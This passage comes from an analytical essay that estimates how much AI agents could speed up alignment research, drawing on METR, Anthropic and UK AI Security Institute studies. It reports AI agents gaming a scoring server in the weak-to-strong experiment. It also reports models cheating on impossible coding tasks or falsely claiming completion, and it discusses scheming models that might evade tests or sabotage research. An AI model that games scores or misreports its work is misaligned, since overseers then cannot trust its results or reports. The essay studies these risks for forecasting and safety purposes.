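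People's estimates of the overall speed-up vary widely. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times some months later. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was about four times the output. Anthropic had relied on a smaller staff survey in a risk report earlier in the year. METR (2026) reviewed that report and concluded that the survey was weak evidence. It criticized the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

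### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI led or collaborated closely in more than 90% of the work, and reached AL5 in none of it. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

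At about the same time, Anthropic judged that it had seen no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and without supervision, and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, the roughly 64% of the work in which Claude collaborates would also have to go 1.6 times as fast. These calculations assume that the index measures shares of human working time, which is uncertain because Anthropic built it from internal messages and documents.

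METR has since spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

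Anthropic's estimates had been moving in the same direction. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the METR assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites speed-ups of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from the documentation for two recent Claude models. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Forecasters should therefore no longer rely on the earlier finding of no sustained doubling, though the new finding is still very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow.

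Individual estimates in the same assessment tend to be much larger. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little effort in informal polls, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

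Anthropic's 30,000 agents match the number in the hypothetical surge, so we can roughly check the assumption that one agent equals one researcher. Suppose the company has 3,000 people in research and engineering, a number chosen for illustration. If agents doubled the rate of progress and progress is proportional to labor, the 30,000 agents did the work of 3,000 people, so each was worth a tenth of a researcher. The true value could be higher, because extra workers usually bring diminishing returns and because there were probably fewer agents in the months that produced these results. It could also be lower, because some of the acceleration had other causes. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* mentions that Anthropic tripled in size within a year, and new staff do research too.

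OpenAI gives no comparable figure for its overall progress. It says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up or deploy. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time. It also says its researchers ran more experiments in 2026 partly because they had more computing power.

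Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. METR is independent, but it worked with data that Anthropic provided, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. None of the figures separates alignment from the rest of AI research and development, most of which aims to make models more capable. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and about 12% of its computing power for research led by AI. If its agents were divided in the same way as the computing power for AI-led research, about 3,600 of the 30,000 would be working on safety. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company considers these shares conservative, because it counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally.

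### Better ways to track automation

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop organized by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Researchers there concluded that the available evidence was too thin to measure how far AI research has been automated, and that much of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to fill the gap, several of which would help convert agent-hours into researcher-years.

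The most direct way to convert agent-hours into researcher-years is an experiment that gives the same research tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to people working with AI. If it used alignment tasks, it would show how much human time an agent replaces and whether human help still improves the result. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled participants. Their results also depend on which tasks the experimenters choose, and are hard to compare from year to year because the participants differ.

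Other metrics are easier to collect but less direct. Software could track whether researchers are spending more of their time on tasks that AI can't do. Companies could measure how often AI-generated results later turn out to have defects, and whether that rate varies with the amount of human review. They could also report how many researchers they employ, how they divide computing power among activities, and what share of their research budget goes to computing. A rising computing share might indicate that AI is replacing labor, but it would also rise if a company trained larger models.

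Chan and colleagues' most useful recommendation for alignment is that companies compare progress in automating safety research with progress in automating capabilities research. They suggest starting with task evaluations and staff surveys broken down by team. They warn that safety research may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehavior. If so, a doubling in the growth of benchmark scores overstates how much the same agents would help with alignment.

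### The conversion to use with a prior on success

The table applies each method to the same hypothetical 30,000 agents. The chances use the earlier convention that a forecaster in 2001 would have given even odds of success by now.

| Method | Assumption | Researcher-years added | Chance, if a trial is a researcher-year | Chance, if a trial is a 1% increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours run | Agents run day and night | 66,000 | 77% | 10% |
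| Human time for finished tasks | Each agent matches one researcher | 15,000 | 43% | 5% |
| Cost | $22.50 per agent-hour, $500,000 per researcher-year | 6,000 | 23% | 2% |
| Speed-up of the whole process | 1,900 people work twice as fast | 950 | 5% | 0.5% |

A prior based on past effort gives the probability of success after a given amount of human research. To apply it to AI research, we need to know how much human research would have advanced alignment equally far. Agent-hours and cost don't measure this. The speed-up of the whole research process comes closest, because it is based on what the research achieved, from which we can infer the labor needed.

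*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* separates the acceleration of research labor from the acceleration of progress, and a prior that counts researcher-years requires the first. The two are equal only if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If the speed of progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, doubling it takes four times the labor. The 1,900 people then do the work of 7,600, and the agents add 2,850 researcher-years instead of 950.

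Nobody has measured the speed-up for alignment, and a surge with more capable agents might not resemble Anthropic's experience in 2026. It is therefore more practical to start from human time for finished tasks, which gives 15,000 researcher-years before discounts, and subtract for poor quality, missing checks, duplication and waiting. A forecaster who starts from a measured speed-up shouldn't subtract these losses again, because the speed-up already includes much of them. The measured speed-up can still serve as a check. If the discounted figure stays far above 2,850 researcher-years, the forecaster needs a reason to expect agents to do more for alignment than they have so far done for developing AI models, such as evidence that they can work well without waiting for people.

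## How good automated alignment research is so far

The surge amounts to 15,000 researcher-years only if an agent's research is as good as a person's. If it is worse, or useful in fewer situations, a forecaster has to apply a quality discount. Three experiments from 2026 give some idea of its size. In two, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (AARs) did better than people on problems where a computer could score every attempt. In the third, agents did all the programming for two open-ended projects but made little progress on the research questions.

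### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by using a weak model to train a stronger one, which they call weak-to-strong supervision. The strong model learns only from the weak model's judgments, many of them wrong, and the aim is for it to outperform the weak model.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model was about eight times the size of its teacher, and the main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

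PGR = (strong model's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its teacher when trained on the teacher's answers, and a PGR of 1 means that it reaches the ceiling.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent got a vague starting direction, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas. Otherwise, the agents chose their own ideas, ran their own experiments and shared results on a forum.

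The comparison favors the agents in two ways. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could start from those methods and invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data therefore worked partly as practice data, which probably inflates the 0.97.

They also tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, adjusting settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging answers to math problems and 0.47 at judging code, about twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the model worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

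A test on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, gave an improvement of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says this test used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it used a different one, with a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 seems not to have been tested on the production system. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the weaker method badly, since they tried only one simple way of reading the larger model's preferences. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

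The agents repeatedly tried to game the score. On the math task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues disqualified the hacks they detected, but none of them had predicted these tricks.

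### What 800 agent-hours were worth

The April experiment was 0.4 researcher-years of work if counted by hours run, and less than 0.04 if counted by cost, at the earlier illustrative price of $500,000 per researcher-year. Counting it by output would require knowing how long the two researchers would have needed to get from 0.23 to 0.97, which nobody knows because they stopped after a week.

If both worked eight hours on each of the seven days, they had spent 112 hours. The table extends their work under four assumptions.

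| How the two researchers might have continued | Further human hours | Researcher-years | Human hours per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good new idea in the next week | 112 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| The same gain in PGR every week | 360 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 23% of the remaining gap closed every week | 1,390 | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| Another full year of work | 4,000 | 2.0 | 5 |

The estimate of the agents' work is 36 times as high in the slowest case as in the fastest. Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive, which suggests that people could have found them fairly soon. But they also report that agents succeeded in many directions the team had expected to fail, and researchers rarely spend much time on directions they expect to fail. It seems too optimistic to assume steady weekly gains from people who are only tuning old methods, so a value between 0.45 and 1.7 human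 hours per agent-hour is a reasonable guess.

That is better than the surge calculation requires. An agent running day and night works about 4.4 times as many hours as a full-time researcher, so it matches the researcher if each of its hours is worth 0.23 human hours. Counting each agent as one researcher therefore looks cautious on a task like this one. But Wen and colleagues chose a task unusually well suited to automation, and the surge would also have to cover the rest of alignment.

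### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next experiment covered more problems and compared agents with more people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. These include sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise), and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

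For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and checked that it had not become much worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

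The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results transferred better than the April ones, perhaps because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimize only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize.

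The human comparison used 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and all had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9).

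The 6.4 hours are the running time of a team of five agents, which makes 32 agent-hours per failure. The seven failures took about 220 agent-hours in total, compared with at most 240 hours of human work on the 30 ideas. By this count, an agent-hour was worth roughly one human hour, which fits the guess from April.

But the people had a harder job, because they submitted a proposal without running it and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents got a score for every attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison and note that researchers at leading companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

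Luck also helps the agents more, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the human figure is the best of six. If all the methods were equally good and their scores contained normally distributed random errors, the highest of 150 scores would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, compared with about 1.3 for the highest of six. The results on the unseen benchmark suggest that much of the improvement is real, but they don't remove this bias from the human comparison.

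Anthropic's announcement makes its agents' lead over people look larger than it was, because it compares the best agent method in each run with the average person. On deception, it reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while human ideas closed 20% on average. The agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human idea, according to the same announcement.

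The fixes for all ten failures also lowered the models' scores for following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. All the drops passed the check, but it reliably detects only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later chose a narrower title and changed the abstract to say that the methods "largely" preserve the models' general capability. The newer wording fits the evidence better.

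In a smaller trial, the agent was weaker than the model it was trying to improve. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best attempt used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging for plans in which each generation of AI helps align the next. However, the agent was optimizing its score on the same automated audit that produced the 65% figure, and the audit covered only the ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many other kinds of behavior.

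### Open-ended research questions

Both AAR studies gave the agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents research questions and asked experts to judge the answers. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the structure of the personas language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resembles the data it was built for.

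For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access, though it couldn't find the original paper's answer online. The researchers who wrote that paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, so they could tell whether the agent had made progress.

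The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify, the conclusions unsupported and the writing close to unreadable. One objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after testing a few that failed. But the agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to crashing computers and hundreds of experiments. The authors liked the early hypotheses, which resembled their own, and found a few minor results interesting.

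The agents struggled when an idea failed. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak negative results and moved to safer ideas. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach.

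More resources would probably not have helped. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days and found a more realistic dataset, but its paper had many of the same faults.

Two projects are very little evidence. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Still, the papers were bad enough that small biases would not have changed the verdict. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the human ideas in Anthropic's August study, so the different outcomes probably have more to do with the type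 of task than with the model's capability.

A much larger experiment found a similar pattern. Between August and November 2026, agents in 35 laboratories published 936 studies, mostly on AI, after people had chosen the broad themes. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of human papers. A Russian account, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives the average scores that two language models awarded to 202 of the agents' papers and to comparable human ones. The agents' papers scored higher for rigor (9.02 out of 10, compared with 7.00) but slightly lower for novelty (7.05, compared with 7.45). Language models may overrate careful presentation, so the gap between 20% and 89% seems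 more informative than the small difference in novelty scores.

### Can volume make up for weak judgment?

"Research taste" is the ability to sense which ideas are worth pursuing. After the April study, Anthropic suggested that the "sheer volume of ideas might compensate" for a lack of it. Agents that can run many cheap experiments might find by brute force the ideas that a researcher with excellent judgment would have thought of directly. Wen and colleagues ask whether research needs taste at all, or only enough diversity.

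The argument is easy to put in numbers. If each idea works with probability q, the chance that at least one of k independent ideas works is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten needs to try about seven for an even chance of success, while an agent whose ideas work one time in a thousand needs to try about 690. If the agent can produce and test an idea for less than a hundredth of what it costs the researcher, it can reach the same chance of success for less money. In the August study, an hour of an agent's work cost about $4 in model use, compared with $150 for an hour of a researcher's time.

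This only works if tests take little computing and expert time too. The August agents could try about 150 methods per failure because each took half an hour to train and a program scored it. If each test took three days, the same computing time would cover one test instead of 144. Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem, because some serious failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days. If an expert had to spend an hour judging each of the 690 ideas, the agent's search would take about four months of that expert's working time.

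Brute force also requires q to be above zero, meaning the agents must at least sometimes propose the kind of idea that would work. Chen and colleagues got agents to propose more unusual ideas by rejecting proposals that an AI judge considered too familiar. On two failures, this made the winning method much more novel than the human ideas. In an independent audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

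The projects in Kirgis and colleagues' study give little support to the idea that brute force works. Dozens of revisions did not fix a weak approach, and the agents had money left for hundreds more. A thousand agents starting separately might have tried more approaches than a single agent revising its own paper, but somebody would then have to find the good papers among the thousand. The AI reviewers might help, since they rejected the bad papers. But every paper they saw was bad, so nobody knows whether they would have recognized a good one.

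Volume could also matter if agents can learn which problems to work on. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that proposing research directions was the only meaningful human role left in the April study. In the August study, which tested part of that role, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But every run began with the same survey of human research, and people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks. The result suggests that agents don't need people to tell them how to improve a given score, though the study didn't test whether agents can decide which scores are worth improving.

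Anthropic's suggestion is therefore convincing for problems with a fast, trustworthy test, but has little support elsewhere. Even where it holds, it doesn't justify adding a bonus to the surge. The 15,000 researcher-years already count all of the agents' labor, including the hundred attempts they might need to match one good human idea.

### Separate discounts for measurable and conceptual work

A single quality discount would have to apply both to the agents that beat 28 researchers and to the agents whose papers the experts rejected. An average would undervalue the first kind of research and greatly overvalue the second. It would also depend on how a laboratory divides its agents between the two, which could change from month to month.

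Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, recommends tracking different kinds of work separately. Empirical research means designing and running experiments for a given idea of what alignment should achieve. Conceptual research means trying to improve that idea and work out how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular system better behaved, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with the early version of Opus 4.8. The quality discount depends mostly on whether there is a good automatic test, so direct work and much empirical research can share one discount for measurable work, while research that depends mainly on judgment needs another.

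*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a range of tasks from "crisp" ones, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, to "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment because researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply. An experiment that looks crisp can contain many fuzzy decisions, such as which behaviors to look for.

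The following discounts are judgments based on the experiments above. They apply to the assumption that one agent equals one full-time researcher.

| Type of research | Central discount | Plausible range | Agents needed to match one researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | 50% | 0–80% | 2 |
| Conceptual | 95% | 80% to nearly 100% | 20 |

For measurable work, speed is no reason for a discount, since both AAR studies suggest that an agent running all day produces at least as much as a researcher. The 50% discount is there because the results are narrower than they look. The best April method was half as effective on code as on chat, another gave no clear gain in production, and the August methods made models somewhat worse at following instructions. The discount's range extends down to zero because human research also often fails to transfer.

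The discount for conceptual work is much less certain, because nobody has run a comparable experiment on it. The questions in Kirgis and colleagues' study were open-ended, but agents could still investigate them by experiment. Deciding what it would mean for a very capable system to be aligned offers even less feedback than those questions did. Still, the agents' literature reviews and early hypotheses were good enough to save a researcher some time, so a discount of 100% would be too pessimistic. The agents ran on models from mid-2026, and the discount could be smaller for a surge with better models.

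Suppose that half of the surge and half of the 10,000 researcher-years of past human work are measurable, and the rest is conceptual. The 7,500 researcher-years of measurable AI labor shrink to 3,750, and the 7,500 of conceptual labor shrink to 375. If each successive 1% increase in cumulative effort is a trial, measurable work rises by 75%, or 56 trials, and conceptual work rises by 7.5%, or seven trials.

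Adding everything together gives 4,125 effective researcher-years, or 35 trials, but this treats all the work as if it had a single discount of 72.5%, which is wrong for both halves. If what alignment still lacks is better training methods, 35 trials is too few. If it lacks an idea about what to aim for or how to measure it, 35 is about five times too many, and moving all 30,000 agents to measurable work would raise the total to 7,500 effective researcher-years without helping to find that idea.

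## Counting only research that can be checked

After the quality discount, the surge of 30,000 agents is equivalent to 3,750 researcher-years of measurable work and 375 of conceptual work. Some of this research may never reach anyone who can use it. Alignment counts as solved only once developers have good grounds for trusting a solution, and they have none if the correct solution is in one of 100,000 unread reports. Research therefore counts as an attempt only if somebody would recognize a solution it produced.

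The verification discount covers two kinds of loss. Reviewers may never look at a good result because they have too much to read, and they may accept a bad one because its mistakes are hard to see. Hiring more reviewers reduces the backlog but does little about mistakes that even a careful reader would miss.

### More output than people can read

The estimated 1,900 people in the field have 950 researcher-years of working time in six months, and they can spend only part of it on review. Software developers' habits give some idea of how much. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that the median participant reviewed other people's code for six to ten hours a week, or about a fifth of a 40-hour week. If alignment researchers did the same, they would have about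 190 researcher-years for review during the surge.

The agents would meanwhile produce 15,000 nominal researcher-years of output, and reviewers can't know which parts are worthless before looking at them. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person would have needed to produce it, the reviewers would check 1,900 researcher-years of output, or 13%. If they spent half their working time on review, they would check 32%. Doubling the number of agents would halve both percentages without increasing the amount of checked research.

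Something similar has happened at a mid-sized software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they take effect. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half.

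| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Together, the figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds while the total tripled. Only about one in eight of the added pull requests got a comment, compared with two in five before.

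The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that such measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. The result suggests that a lot of work doesn't need careful human reading if tests and users will soon expose its faults. But a flaw in an argument that a very capable model is safe might go unnoticed until someone relied on the argument.

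### Wrong results that pass review

Suppose agents submit 1,000 solutions and 1% of them are right. Reviewers accept 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, which would be good performance on a difficult subject. They accept nine of the ten right solutions and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the accepted solutions are right.

In general, if a share q of the candidates is right and reviewers accept a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, the share of accepted solutions that are right is

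qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

The result depends heavily on b, the share of wrong candidates that reviewers accept, because almost all candidates are wrong. For nine out of ten accepted solutions to be right, reviewers in the example could accept only one in 1,000 wrong candidates. The result also depends on q, the share of candidates that are right, and 1% is generous for complete solutions to a problem that nobody has solved in 25 years. If only one candidate in 1,000 is right, the share of accepted solutions that are right falls from 15% to under 2%.

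Reviewers are almost certain to accept at least one right answer from this surge, but developers don't know which of the 59 accepted solutions are right. If they act on the first that passes review, they have a 15% chance of having solved alignment and an 85% chance of wrongly believing they have. A forecaster who looks only at right answers would miss this risk and call the surge a success.

Now suppose the agents submit ten times as many candidates, again with 1% right, but the reviewers have no more time. They can review 1,000 candidates carefully and ignore the rest, or give each of the 10,000 a tenth of the time. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that hurried reviewers accept 70% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones.

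| Candidates | Review | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All, carefully | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 at random, carefully | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10,000 | All, quickly | 70 | 1,980 | 3% |

With careful review, the extra 9,000 attempts achieve nothing. Quick review finds more right answers but buries them among nearly 2,000 wrong ones.

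A second review helps a great deal if the reviewers make independent mistakes. Sending the 59 accepted candidates to another reviewer with the same error rates would raise the share of correct candidates from 15% to 77% and would add only 6% to the reviewing work. But if half of the wrong candidates that got through would fool any reviewer, the share would rise only to about 24%.

Nobody has measured these error rates for alignment research, but they can be high for automated tests of software. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests of a well-known coding benchmark. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't respond to feedback, so METR doesn't treat this as a basic limit on what agents can do. Tests can also reject correct solutions because,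 as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains, programmers often write a test for one particular change. OpenAI adds that such flaws have recently become easier to find.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that undetected mistakes are a central danger of automating alignment. In the plan they consider, each generation of AI agents helps people align the next generation and estimate how likely it is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new model, which then helps with the same work on its successor.

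A program that uses AI agents for alignment research might fail to find a solution, but its developers would at least know that. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about research that looks convincing but is wrong, because developers would then deploy a dangerous model believing it was safe. Their argument assumes that the agents are not trying to sabotage the research. Work from agents that might be doing so could contribute nothing or even set the research back.

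The mistakes come from fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is unreliable. People judge other fuzzy tasks well, such as recognizing a bus in a photograph, where the rules are hard to write down but anyone can easily tell whether an answer is right. It is much harder to judge whether an honesty test on today's models is evidence about a far more capable one. Experts may all be wrong in the same direction, and an agent that learns from their approval will learn to repeat their errors.

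Human science has the same weakness. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without evidence, that a substance called the aether carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physicists usually correct mistakes like this because they can test their ideas, but psychologists do so less reliably because their tests are less decisive.

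Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Reviewers with a huge number of papers to check will hurry, and eventually the arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

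AI models already misreport their work on hard tasks. In tests by their developers, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task 29% of the time. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. AI errors could plausibly become harder to catch than human ones, but this prediction is based on reasoning rather than measurement. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could test it, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

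Correct papers can still lead to a wrong conclusion if they all depend on the same false assumption. Suppose a model has an even chance of being a schemer, and each of ten tests would catch half of all schemers and never flag a model that isn't one. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption about how models behave and so can't catch any schemer. Then the chance that the model is scheming is still about 17% after it passes all ten, and would stay at about 17% if it passed another 90 tests that relied on the same assumption.

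Shared assumptions are a serious problem for counting research labor. A hundred tests take ten times as much work as ten, and a count of researcher-years would include all of it, even if every test relied on the same assumption. The only useful work left would then be to find out whether that assumption is true. Bowkis and colleagues note that such connections between papers can be complicated and hard to see. Asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter avoids some of the difficulty, but people then have to trust the agent's choice.

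### Feedback that would come too late

In most fields, experience eventually exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Griffin, also at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment may lack this protection. Researchers often have to choose between tests that are safe and tests that measure what they care about. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while trying it on cells in a dish harms nobody but may reveal little about how it would affect patients.

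Research that makes AI more capable has fairly good options for getting feedback between these extremes. A research idea is hard to judge in advance, but a good one eventually improves a model's benchmark scores, and a bad one mostly wastes time and money. Even something as vague as a document on company culture has some effect on profits. Griffin claims only that collecting this feedback is not itself dangerous, not that the research is safe, since it could produce a misaligned system.

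The most direct test of alignment is to deploy the system, but developers could not count on a second attempt if it caused a catastrophe. Safe tests are indirect, and agents trained to produce research that looks good to human judges could produce misleading research. Griffin thinks a lot depends on whether researchers can find tasks with feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. If they can't, automated alignment could fail even if the problem has a solution.

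This changes the meaning of the 15% in the earlier example. With safe feedback, developers could try the 59 accepted solutions one after another, discard the failures and end up with a right one, so false acceptances would only waste time. Without it, they would have to choose one without knowing whether it was right, and a false acceptance could be catastrophic.

### Starting with research that experiments can check

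These difficulties don't affect all alignment research equally. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is what he calls "number go up", where a score shows whether the work succeeded, as in both experiments with Anthropic's AARs. In normal science, people have to interpret experiments and choose between explanations, but they can test each explanation with further experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. In conceptual research, they can only think about the arguments and discuss them.

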